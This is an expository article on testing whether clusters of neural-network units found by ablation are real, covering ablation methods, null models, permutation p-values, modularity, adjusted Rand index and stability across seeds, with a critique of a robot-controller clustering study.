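# Testing whether modules found by ablation in neural networks are real: null models and stability across seeds

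## What an ablation-derived cluster is and what a test of it must show

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, and nobody decides in advance which part of the network will do which job. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to find out afterwards which part does what. One of their methods, similar to the study of brain injuries, is to disable a part and see what the network can no longer do. When disabling any one of several parts causes the same kind of damage, researchers often group those parts and call the group a module, meaning a part of the network with its own function.

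The groups usually come from a clustering algorithm, which sorts items by similarity. These algorithms return groups even when the data contain none, so a claim to have found a module needs more evidence. Researchers test such claims by comparing their groups with those expected by chance and by repeating the analysis to see whether the same groups appear.

### Units and ablation

The smallest part that researchers usually remove is a neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on one number. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. Many image classifiers use convolutional channels, each of which applies one small filter across the whole image. Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one, and a block of neurons, which works on one word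 at a time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives the usual picture, in which every head and every neuron adds its output to a shared running vector, the residual stream, and later parts of the network take their input from it. Some researchers also remove learned features, which are patterns of activity that a second network has picked out across many neurons. Neurons, channels, heads and features are all units, meaning parts that a researcher can remove one at a time.

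Ablating a unit (called "lesioning" in older papers) always means replacing its output with another value, because later layers still need a number from it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) sets out the options. If A(x) is the unit's output on input x, zero ablation replaces it with 0, mean ablation with the average of A over many inputs, and resample ablation with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation also uses the output on another input, but that input is chosen deliberately. In one of the paper's examples, Mary and John go to the store, Mary gives an apple to someone, and GPT-2 correctly fills in "John". The counterfactual prompt changes only the names, which are chosen at random, so the replacement value still carries information about the grammar and the scene but not about who is who.

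The choice of replacement matters because, as Li and Janson explain, a replacement can do damage in two ways. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is damage from the replacement itself, which may give later layers false information or values they never received in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the fixed value that does the least damage. Since a fixed value also carries no information about the input, any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median head or neuron block in GPT-2 small, the best fixed value did only 11% of the damage of zero ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. It did 33% of the damage of mean ablation and 18% of the damage of resampling.

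*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every test prompt is an English sentence, a unit's average output may still carry the information that the text is English, and a unit that does nothing else will look useless. Whether this is a flaw depends on the question, since someone studying one narrow task may want to leave general grammar intact.

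The reverse experiment, keeping a group of units and replacing everything else, is just as sensitive to the choice of replacement values. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the rest of the network was replaced with zeros, but in only 3% when it was replaced with resampled values. Zeroing raised the survival rate for a reason unrelated to the group. Most of what the model writes pushes against the token it finally predicts, and zeroing also removes that opposition.

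Papers on modules use different ablation methods. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, set all weights into and out of a group of neurons to zero. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, sets the outputs of attention heads to zero, while Wang sets them to their average. Because the methods differ, their damage figures are not on a common scale.

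### From effect profiles to clusters

Suppose a researcher ablates six units of a network, one at a time, and records how many percentage points of accuracy the network loses on each of four tasks. Each row of the resulting table is one unit's effect profile.

| Unit | Addition | Counting | Translation | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
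| 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Units 1, 2 and 3 look like number units, units 4 and 5 look like language units, and unit 6 seems to contribute a little to every task. A common algorithm for grouping units like these is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of groups, here two. The algorithm takes two rows as starting centres, assigns every row to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its rows. It repeats the assignment and averaging until nothing changes. The distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Units 1 and 2 are 2.6 apart, while units 1 and 4 are 20.7 apart. If the algorithm starts from rows 1 and 4, it ends with the groups {1, 2, 3, 6} and {4, 5}.

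That procedure always returns groups, even when there are none to find. If the table is filled with random numbers, k-means still divides it into two clusters, or into three if it is set to find three. Methods for graphs, which are sets of points with links between them, have the same problem. Newman and Girvan's procedure in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* removes links one after another, and any graph will break into pieces if enough links are removed. The fact that an algorithm returned clusters is therefore not evidence that the network has parts.

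Many researchers group units by measures that take less computation than effect profiles, such as strong weights between units or correlated activity, and then use ablation to check the groups. Xu, who clusters attention heads by whether they focus sharply on the same inputs, lists three situations that would give the same clusters. The heads may carry out a function together. They may only respond to a common upstream signal and contribute little to the output. Or they may all add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels, in which case removing them could even improve performance.

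### Four questions that a cluster can pass or fail

To test whether the data have more structure than chance would produce, a researcher needs a null model, which generates data or networks that lack the claimed structure but keep certain other properties. One way is to shuffle each column of the table above separately. Each task keeps its list of losses, but any tendency for the same unit to affect both addition and counting is removed. The researcher then clusters each shuffled table in the same way as the original and compares the results. What the comparison shows depends on which properties the null model keeps. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), for example, creates null networks by shuffling the weights within each layer, so a network cannot beat them just by having many zero weights or a few large ones. A network that does beat them has structure beyond those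 properties, but the test does not show whether that structure relates to function.

A separate comparison tests the cluster's function. It compares the damage from ablating the cluster with the damage from ablating a matched random control, a randomly chosen set of units of the same size and often from the same layers. The control is necessary because ablating any thirty units does some damage. But even if ablating the cluster does more damage than ablating a random set, the damage may not be specific to the task being tested. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used attribution, a gradient-based estimate of what ablating each unit would do, to pick out the heads and neuron blocks that matter for each of six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the chosen set hurt performance more than ablating a random set with the same number of each kind of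 part. But the chosen parts were important for nearly all the tasks, not just their own. With one attribution method, ablating a task's own set reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' sets did; with another method, the gap was 5.4 points.

A third worry is that the clustering program often makes random choices, so its clusters can change with the algorithm seed, the number that fixes those choices, even when the network stays the same. In the toy table, starting k-means from rows 1 and 6 instead of rows 1 and 4 gives the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, which moves unit 6 to the other cluster. For this reason, Wang clustered GPT-2's heads with ten algorithm seeds. Stability across algorithm seeds is weak evidence that the clusters are real, because an algorithm with no random step returns identical clusters every time,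 even from pure noise.

The training seed fixes the random starting weights and usually the order of the training examples, so changing it means training a new network from scratch on the same task. If a cluster reappears in the new network, it probably reflects the task or the architecture rather than an accident of one training run. Researchers also look for the same clusters at another checkpoint (a saved copy from an earlier point in training) or in a model of another size. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports on ten networks for each dataset. That design can show whether the tendency to form clusters recurs, but it does not establish the stronger claim that the same clusters recur.

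The four answers are largely independent, and "natural" has no agreed definition. Newman and Girvan use "natural divisions" to mean groups with dense links inside and sparse links between them, a definition based on wiring alone. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* uses a similar definition for "module" but also gives the dictionary's, on which a module performs a specified function and can be replaced by another that performs the same function. Hod and colleagues want a group of neurons to perform a sub-task that a human can understand. They measure two proxies for this, how much the network needs the group and how consistently its neurons are associated with particular features of the input. Xu wants removal to do damage in the expected direction. Li and Subramani add that the same units should recur across examples of a task and should differ from those of unrelated tasks.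 Two papers can therefore both report modules without having tested the same claim, so it is more useful to ask which of the four questions each has answered.

### How surprising is a result?

Comparisons with null models and with random controls both end in a count. A researcher has one observed result and m null samples, and b of those samples are at least as extreme as the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the right way to turn the count into a probability:

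p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the cluster is nothing special, its result is one more draw from the same distribution as the m null samples, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that at most b null samples match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1), or a little lower when the same shuffle can turn up twice. The more obvious formula, b/m, understates this chance. With 20 null samples, a researcher who accepts every result with b/m of 0.05 or less will accept 2 in 21 clusters that are nothing special, almost 10%, while believing the rate to be 5%.

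The minimum value of p therefore depends only on the number of null samples. With five controls, p cannot fall below 1/6, about 0.17, however large the effect. With the nineteen controls that Hod and colleagues drew for each group of neurons, it can reach 0.05; with fifty, 1/51, or about 0.02; and with the 320 shuffles in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, 1/321, or about 0.003. Xu draws five controls and reports the share of them that did as much damage as the cluster, which was often "0/5". About one in six clusters no more important than the controls would do as well. The effect may still be real, but five controls are too few to show it by count alone, so the evidence has to come from the size of the effect.

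The limit that the number of controls sets on the smallest possible p-value matters more when a researcher tests many clusters. With 19 controls, a cluster has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all by luck, so among sixteen clusters an average of 0.8 will do so even if none is real. The null samples must also go through every step that the real data went through. If the researcher tests only the best-looking of several clusters, they must also pick the best-looking cluster from each null sample.

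Researchers with few controls often report a z-score instead:

z = (observed result − average of the null samples) / (standard deviation of the null samples)

The z-score is unbounded, which makes it both attractive and risky. Five controls give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. If their effects follow a bell curve, the estimate will typically be between about a third of the true value and 1.7 times it, so the same effect could yield a z of 1.2 or of nearly 6. The usual conversion to probabilities is also unreliable. A z above 1.64 should occur by chance 5% of the time, but it occurs about 10% of the time when the mean and standard deviation come from only five controls. The effects also may not follow a bell curve, which is why *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* cautions readers about its own z-statistics.

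Two of Xu's results from OLMo 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, show how much the z-score depends on the spread of the controls. In one test, ablating a cluster of five heads raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 1.85, against an average of 0.60 for the controls, and the z-score was 1.83. In the other, ablating ten heads raised the loss by only 1.44, but the z-score was 36. The controls in the second test happened to have almost identical effects, and the z-score divides by their standard deviation, which was 0.043 against 0.69 in the first test. Xu says that the 36 does not mark the strongest effect. By the permutation formula, both results have the same p-value on loss, 1/6.

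### Scoring a grouping and comparing two

For clusters in a graph the standard measure of structure is the modularity score, Q, which Newman and Girvan proposed. *Modularity and community structure in networks* describes it as the number of links inside groups minus the number one would expect if the links fell at random, up to a constant factor. *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) gives a form that is easy to compute by hand:

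Q = sum over clusters of [ l/M − (d/2M)² ]

M is the number of links in the graph, l is the number inside the cluster, and d is the number of link ends that belong to the cluster's units. For weighted links, sums of weights replace counts. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the cluster if every unit kept its number of links but had random partners.

To compute Q for the toy table, we can link any two units whose profiles lie less than 10 apart. This gives seven links: all six among units 1, 2, 3 and 6, and one between 4 and 5. With the clusters {1, 2, 3, 6} and {4, 5}, every link is internal. The first cluster contributes 6/7 − (12/14)² and the second 1/7 − (2/14)², so Q is 0.24. Q is this low because a cluster with 12 of the 14 link ends would contain most of the links anyway, and Q corrects for this. The other grouping, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, cuts three links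 and scores only 0.03. *Modularity and community structure in networks* treats a positive Q as a sign of possible structure. Algorithms that search for the grouping with the highest Q can reach positive values even in random graphs, so Q, like any other score, needs a null model.

To say how well two groupings agree, most researchers use the adjusted Rand index, or ARI. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, build it up from pairs of units. The plain Rand index, RI, is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, either because both put the pair together or because both keep it apart. Many pairs agree by accident, so the adjusted version subtracts the agreement that chance would give and rescales:

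ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

If one grouping puts a fraction s of all pairs together and the other puts a fraction t together, the expected RI is st + (1 − s)(1 − t).

The two k-means results above, {1, 2, 3, 6}, {4, 5} and {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, differ only in where they place unit 6. Of the 15 pairs of units, the first grouping puts 7 together and the second puts 6 together. They agree on 10 pairs, so the RI is 0.67. The RI expected by chance is (7/15)(6/15) + (8/15)(9/15), or 0.51, which gives an ARI of 0.32. Moving one unit out of six therefore lowers the ARI from 1 to about a third, but with hundreds of units a single move would barely change it.

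Gates and Ahn complain that almost no study justifies its definition of "chance". The standard formula assumes that units are shuffled at random among clusters whose number and sizes stay fixed, but k-means fixes only the number. Letting the sizes vary makes little difference in the toy example, where the ARI is 0.33 if chance means any division of the six units into two clusters. If chance means a division into any number of clusters, the ARI for the same two groupings is 0.13. An ARI near 1 or near 0 usually changes little when chance is defined differently, but a middling one depends on the definition.

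The ARI also assumes that both groupings sort the same units. Two runs with different algorithm seeds meet this condition because they use the same network. But neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in a network trained from a different seed, so computing an ARI across training seeds requires first matching the units of the two networks.

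## How clustering finds groups in data that has none

Statisticians and network scientists encountered false clusters long before anyone clustered the parts of a neural network, and they developed most of the remedies now in use. In the simplest case, each unit is described by a single number.

### Two groups from evenly spread points

Suppose a researcher ablates 100 units one at a time and records how much accuracy the network loses on a single task. The losses are evenly spaced from 0.005 to 0.995 percentage points, in steps of 0.01, so no gap separates one kind of unit from another. The researcher then runs k-means with two groups.

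Wherever the algorithm starts, it ends up cutting the list near the middle. If the cut is at b, the group averages are b/2 and (1 + b)/2, and the next cut falls halfway between them, at 1/4 + b/2. Each round therefore halves the distance between the cut and 0.5. A cut that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.35, then to 0.425, then to 0.4625. Every algorithm seed gives the same two groups, except for perhaps a unit or two at the boundary, so the ARI between runs is close to 1.

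The groups also score well on the usual measures. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. Each half covers an interval half as wide, so its variance is a quarter of that, 1/48, and the split "explains" 75% of the variance. Splitting the values into k equal groups leaves a variance of 1/(12k²), so three groups explain 89% and ten explain 99%. An ordinary t-test on the two halves, which compares the difference between their averages with the spread inside each half, gives a t of about 17 and a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

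These calculations are all correct, even though the data have no groups. K-means searches for the cut that leaves the least variance within the groups, and any data set has such a cut. The reruns agree because this data set has only one such cut. The t-test compares the low half of a sorted list with the high half, which would differ in any list.

### A reference for the variance explained

One remedy is to find out how much variance the same algorithm would remove from data without groups. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic for this purpose. The researcher clusters the real data into k groups and adds up the squared distances of all points from their group averages, which gives W(k). The researcher then generates reference data sets, in the simplest version by spreading points evenly over the same range,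 and clusters each of them in the same way. The gap is the difference on a logarithmic scale:

Gap(k) = average of log W(k) in the reference data − log W(k) in the real data

The calculation runs for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The usual rule picks the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap for k + 1 minus an allowance for simulation error.

For the 100 evenly spread losses, the real and reference data are alike, so the gap stays near zero at every k and the rule picks one group. If instead half the losses lie between 0 and 0.1 and half between 0.9 and 1, the gap, using natural logarithms, is −0.9 for one group, 3.2 for two and 2.9 for three, so the rule picks two. The rule takes the first k that qualifies rather than the k with the highest gap because four groups, with each real group cut in half, would also have a gap of 3.2.

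In simulations by Tibshirani and colleagues, the gap statistic usually did better than earlier methods, but it has done worse on complicated data. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gene measurements from cancer patients, and the gap kept rising as groups were added, whatever structure the data had.

The result depends heavily on the reference data. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, calls it more practical to scramble each column of the real data separately than to spread points evenly. With a single task, scrambling is useless because it only reorders the list. With two tasks, it can make data without groups look clustered. Suppose removing any one of the 100 units lowers accuracy on counting exactly as much as on addition. The losses then form a straight diagonal line when plotted against each other, still evenly spread and without groups. Two clusters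 explain 75% of the variance, as before. After the columns are scrambled, the points fill a square, and the best split into two clusters explains only about 37.5%, because it reduces the variance in only one direction.

The real data would score better than nearly every scrambled copy. That result shows that units which matter for addition also matter for counting, but it is not evidence of two kinds of unit. Ablation data could easily have this shape, since units may differ by degree in how much they matter for every task. Li and Subramani found that the parts important for one task were important for nearly all the tasks they tested, which is consistent with this explanation.

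### High modularity in random graphs

Clusters also arise by chance in graphs, though in a slightly different way. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied graphs in which every pair of points has the same probability of a link. With 200 points and a probability of 2%, such a graph has about 400 links. A random division into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group, but the best division into seven groups typically puts about 36 inside each. The best division therefore has 63% of all links inside groups, compared with 14% for a random division, and its Q is about 0.49, twice the score of the toy table in the previous section.

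The score is high because the algorithm searches for a division with many internal links. A typical division of a random graph is unremarkable, but there are so many possible divisions that one with many internal links almost always exists. Guimerà and colleagues showed that a random graph can have as high a Q as a graph built with modules. Their formulas rest on simplifying assumptions, such as groups of equal size, but a computer search for the best divisions gave similar values. They conclude that researchers should always compare Q with its value in a random graph.

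That comparison protects against false groups that arise by chance, but not against those that arise from a gradient. If 200 points are placed in a circle and each is linked to its two nearest neighbours on either side, the graph also has 400 links. Every point has the same surroundings, so there are no boundaries between groups. Yet a formula that Guimerà and colleagues give for such lattices puts the Q of its best division at about 0.83, far above the random graph's 0.49. A researcher who links each unit to the units with the most similar effect profiles could get a similar graph; the 100 evenly spread losses, for example, would give a chain.

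Even when a graph does have modules, the grouping with the highest Q may not show them. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) describes a ring of 24 groups. Each group has five points, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to the next group. Treating each group as its own module gives a Q of 0.8674, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises Q to 0.8712. Q rises because, in a graph of this size, slightly less than one link would be expected between two neighbouring groups by chance, so the single link counts as a surplus.

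Many other groupings score almost as well as the best. If a graph has 20 groups of similar size with few links between them, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways of combining the 20 groups, and many of them score nearly the same. This minimum doubles with each additional group, so the problem is worst in graphs that really are modular.

Good and colleagues compared high-scoring groupings of a 482-point network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. The groupings differed in their large modules as well as their small ones, and differences in the two largest accounted for almost half of the total disagreement. In a random graph with the same number of links per point, the high-scoring groupings matched each other better on the largest groups than in the real network, so more agreement between runs was not a sign of more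 structure.

Rerunning a single algorithm can also make the answer look more settled than it is. The Louvain method, a fast way to find groupings with high Q, returned groupings that were more alike than the full range of good solutions. The average density of links inside modules varied less than half as much across these groupings as across those from a slower, broader search.

### What agreement between reruns measures

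Many researchers choose the number of clusters by stability. They cluster several samples of the data and keep the number for which the results agree best. They reason that the algorithm would have to split a real cluster if given too many groups and merge real ones if given too few, and that the clusters it split or merged would vary from sample to sample.

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál studied algorithms that minimise a score, such as the variance inside groups. They defined instability as the expected disagreement between the clusterings of two independent samples, and proved that it shrinks to zero as the samples grow if the score has a single best solution. That solution need not match any real groups. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means has exactly one best solution for every k, which is k intervals of equal width, so two, five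 and fifty groups are all perfectly stable by this criterion.

Clustering is unstable when several solutions tie for best, usually because the data are symmetric. In one of their examples, the data form two real groups, spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and the algorithm is set to find three. It has to cut one of the groups in half. If the groups are equally large, either cut is as good as the other, so the answer changes from sample to sample, and the instability correctly indicates that three is wrong. But if the second group is even slightly larger, cutting that one is always better with enough data, so the three-group answer becomes stable even though there are still only two real groups.

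Four years later von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper, called part of this result an artifact. The theorem assumes an algorithm that always finds the best solution, but ordinary k-means can end with different groups when it starts from different centres, as it did on the toy table. Suppose the data have two well-separated groups and k-means starts with three centres, at least one in each group. The extra centre tends to stay in the group where it began, so about half the runs split one group and the rest split the other. This disagreement shows that three clusters are too many. She reports a proof for two bell-shaped groups on a line and a particular way of choosing the starting centres, and she expects the result to hold more widely. She limits the claim to compact, well-separated groups, around ten rather than a hundred, and to detecting too many clusters. With too few clusters, the result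 can be stable or unstable.

Her defence makes stability a reasonable way to choose k once a researcher knows that separate groups exist, but it does not help establish that they exist. On the 100 evenly spread losses, ordinary k-means with two groups settles on the same cut from any start, as the ideal algorithm would. Many researchers also restart k-means repeatedly and keep only the best result, which makes it behave more like the ideal algorithm and removes much of the disagreement that von Luxburg relies on.

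Stability also depends on how much the data change between runs. Von Luxburg points out that if the changes are too small, the algorithm will always return the same clusters and the stability means nothing, while large changes may destroy real structure. Changing only the algorithm seed leaves the data unchanged, so it is the mildest test available. She also notes that disagreement between runs tends to rise with the number of clusters, even in data with no real groups, and describes a correction that divides the observed instability by the instability of null data. In her experience the correction often made no difference, but she had not studied it thoroughly and knew of no convincing comparison of the different methods.

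### Testing groups on the data that made them

The t-test in the first example failed because such tests assume that the groups were chosen before anyone looked at the data. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) measured this error in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, using 2,000 simulated data sets, each with 100 points scattered at random around a single centre. They divided each set into three clusters and tested whether two of the clusters had different averages. A valid test would give a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of the sets, but the ordinary test gave very small p-values much more often.

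Gao and colleagues found that clustering half the points and testing the other half does not fix the problem. In the example with evenly spread losses, clustering 50 of the 100 units puts the cut near 0.5. To test the other 50, the researcher must first assign them to the two groups, and can only do so by whether their own losses fall below or above 0.5. The test then compares low values with high values again, and t is still about 12.

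Their own solution changes the comparison. An ordinary p-value is the probability that noise alone would put two averages at least as far apart as the observed ones. Gao and colleagues count only those cases in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. To find them, they slide the two clusters towards or away from each other and record the distances at which the algorithm still returns them. In one of their examples the averages were 4 apart, and the clusters survived at every distance from 2.8 upwards. The p-value is then, in outline:

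p = probability of a distance of at least 4 / probability of a distance of at least 2.8

Noise would rarely put two averages 4 apart, but it would also rarely put them 2.8 apart, so the ratio of the two probabilities need not be small. On data without groups, this test gave false positives at the intended rate.

The original method covers hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging the two most similar ones. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends it to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) extends it to differences in one measurement, which in an ablation study could be the loss on one task. The basic version assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, is independent from point to point and has a known, constant variance. Researchers often have to estimate the noise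 from the same data, and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) shows that this trades protection against false positives for the ability to detect real differences. Ablation data may well break the other assumptions, because units in the same network affect one another and a few can have far larger effects than the rest.

Even a valid p-value would not show that the units form separate groups, because the test only compares averages. If the 100 losses reflect true differences between units, with little noise, then the upper half does have a higher average than the lower half, and a correct test should detect this even though the units form a continuous range.

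The same problem can affect comparisons with random controls. If the losses add up when units are removed together, ablating the 50 units in the upper group causes a loss of 37.5 percentage points, against an average of 25 for 50 units picked at random. The cluster's loss is larger only because the researcher selected units with high losses. A control set matched for individual losses as well as size would remove this difference. Grouping units by something unrelated to their losses would also remove it, and a cluster that still did more damage than random sets would then be more informative.

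### Clusters as summaries

Clusters can be useful even when they are not separate groups. Clothing makers sell small, medium and large although body sizes vary continuously. K-means can represent a real cluster with a complicated shape only by breaking it into several round pieces, and von Luxburg similarly argues that it then hardly matters whether there are five pieces or seven. Good and colleagues found that some summary statistics stay similar even when the groups do not match. Their two search methods gave average module densities of 1.42 and 1.52 for the bacterial network, which are fairly close given how much the groupings differed. They also cite Kleinberg's proof that no definition of a cluster can meet three intuitive requirements at once, and later work that reached the opposite conclusion by a different approach.

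Groups that are only meant to summarize the data need no null model. Labeling each of the 100 units "low-loss" or "high-loss" keeps 75% of the variance. But the researcher chose the number of groups, and three or four would have served as well. The labels give no reason to think that a unit with a loss of 0.49 does a different job from one with a loss of 0.51. A researcher who calls the groups modules is claiming that the network treats them differently, and a good summary is not enough to support that claim.

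### Running the null through the whole procedure

Genomics researchers have learned from consensus clustering how misleading stability can be. Many of them use this method to sort patients into types of disease. It clusters many random subsamples of the patients and records how often each pair lands in the same group. When the groups are clear, nearly every pair is together almost always or almost never, so researchers can look for the number of groups that leaves the fewest pairs in between.

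John and colleagues applied this rule to simulated patients who all came from a single group. As the number of clusters rose from two to ten, ambiguous pairs became steadily rarer, so the rule selected ten. This happened partly because, with ten clusters, most pairs are apart in nearly every run, whatever the data look like. A related method with a different stability score selected two for the same patients. Each method was biased toward a certain number of clusters, and neither could return the correct answer of one.

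Their own method, M3C, generates null data sets from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same correlations between genes as the real data. It runs the same subsampling, clustering and scoring on each null data set, then compares the real stability score for each number of clusters with the null scores for that number. Because the null data keep the correlations, a gradient like the diagonal line of losses would not count as structure merely for being long and thin.

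John and colleagues used M3C to reanalyse seven published data sets. In two of them, one of patients with lupus and one of breast cancers, the original researchers had reported seven types, but the reanalysis found no significant evidence of any groups (the lowest p-values were 0.15 and 0.27). The other five showed structure, though the number of types M3C identified matched the published number in only one.

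A high p-value does not prove that the patients form one group, because the test could miss real but weak clusters. A low p-value shows that the data do not behave like a single bell-shaped cloud, but they could still form a single lopsided or flat-topped one. The method also gives a separate p-value for each number of clusters, so a researcher who reports the lowest has had several chances to get a low value by luck. For a set of ovarian cancers, the lowest was 0.0078, for five groups. If M3C tried every number from two to ten, the simplest correction multiplies this by nine, to 0.07. That correction is probably too harsh, because the nine tests overlap. A researcher can correct for this directly by finding the lowest p-value for each null data set too, and counting how often it is at least as low as the one from the real data.

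The same goes for every other choice a researcher makes. Suppose someone studying ablation profiles drops the units with small effects, rescales the rest, tries two to ten clusters with fifty restarts each and reports the most stable result. Each null table then needs the same filtering, rescaling, restarts and choice of k before the researcher compares its most stable result with the real one. An ARI of 0.95 between reruns is weak evidence by itself, because tables of evenly spread losses would also give 0.95. It would be some evidence of real groups if the null tables typically gave a much lower ARI, such as 0.4.

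## Grouping neurons by what their removal does: a driving network and small classifiers

Two early studies grouped units by their effects on a network's output. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, used ablation on a network that drives a robot. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, used gradients on networks that recognise handwritten digits. These networks were tiny compared with the language models analysed in 2026, but researchers still have to decide what to compare the clusters with and which kind of similarity to cluster by.

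### Six types of neuron group in a robot's controller

The robot has to guide a metal loop along a curving wire without letting the two touch. Its network passes an image through three convolutional layers and then two fully connected layers, of 400 and 200 neurons. The network's three outputs set how far the robot moves forward, how far it moves sideways and how far it rotates.

Lillian and colleagues divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of adjacent neurons (20 per group, if this is the layer of 200). For each group in turn, they set all its weights and biases to zero, recorded the outputs for 24 images, and restored it. They ignored the forward motion because it hardly varied. Each group's effect profile therefore had 48 numbers, one for sideways motion and one for rotation on each image.

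Lillian and colleagues repeated this in five trials. In each trial they trained a new network from new random weights and on different wire paths, so comparing trials tests the groups across training seeds. Since the neurons of one network have no counterparts in another, they matched the groups by their effects. They normalised the profiles within each trial, pooled all 50 and clustered them with k-means. They treated groups from different networks as counterparts if they fell in the same cluster.

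To choose the number of clusters they used the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is then

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. A point that is on average 2 away from its own cluster and 4 away from the next one scores 0.5, and a point midway between two clusters scores about 0.

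Lillian and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 2 to 12, and six gave the highest score, 0.309. The other scores were close together, but the score for six was 4.9 interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the scores) above the median. All six clusters contained groups from at least four of the five trials, and three contained groups from all five. They conclude that there are six types of neuron group, that these types recur whenever the network is retrained, and that the network has "clear localization of function", as the human brain does.

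### What a null model would have to keep

Lillian and colleagues ran no null model. They compared the silhouette score for six clusters only with the scores for other numbers of clusters. A silhouette of 0.309 means little by itself, because data with no real clusters can score higher. For example, 48 points evenly spaced along a line and cut into six groups of eight have a silhouette of 0.50.

The robot data may be closer to that line than one would expect from 48 numbers per profile. Lillian and colleagues report that ablating a group shifted the output in one direction whatever the image. If so, the 24 sideways numbers mostly vary together, as do the 24 rotation numbers, and each group has little more than two independent numbers. Some of this comes from the architecture. A neuron in that layer feeds the outputs directly and its value is never negative, so removing it can push a given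 output only one way, even in an untrained network.

Scrambling each of the 48 columns separately would therefore be a bad null model. The scrambled points would have silhouettes close to zero, and the real data would score higher just because their columns are correlated, like the diagonal line of losses in the previous section. Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, argue that the null model should keep dependence between variables and every other feature of the data that the researcher would not count as clustering.

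In their first example they clustered 17,430 Americans by savings, income, education and five other variables. Their null model kept the correlations and the overall spread of each variable, but had no separate classes. The silhouette score of the real data was highest for two clusters, the number the usual rule would choose, but the null data scored about as well with two clusters. The z-scores were highest for eight clusters (4.481) and three (4.476). So choosing the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score can give the wrong number even when the data differ from the null model.

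For the robot, a suitable null would consist of 50 artificial profiles in five sets of ten, with the same correlations as the real ones and no gaps. It should also keep the mix of small and large effects, since only a few groups changed the robot's action much. The researcher would then normalise each set, try 2 to 12 clusters and note how far the best score exceeds the others. This procedure would show how often a peak like the isolated one at six clusters occurs by chance.

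The mixing of trials within clusters is weaker evidence than it looks. If each cluster had eight members and the trial labels were assigned at random, a cluster would contain all five trials 39% of the time and at least four 90% of the time, which is close to what Lillian and colleagues found. The mixing does count against the idea that every network was organised in its own way, because the clusters would then have separated the trials. But five samples from a single continuous distribution would mix just as well, and normalising each trial separately probably increases the overlap.

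The groups themselves have a more basic problem. Lillian and colleagues justify ablating adjacent neurons by pointing out that convolutions preserve the layout of an image, though they concede that the division might be arbitrary. It is arbitrary in a fully connected layer, because one can reorder the neurons, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. Twenty adjacent neurons are therefore in effect twenty random ones. If the layer did contain six types of neuron in equal numbers, each group would hold three or four of every type, and its profile would be a blend. The clusters may reflect which type happened to be slightly more common in each group, and they cannot show where in the layer a function sits. Drawing the ten groups again at random from the same networks would have tested this with little extra work.

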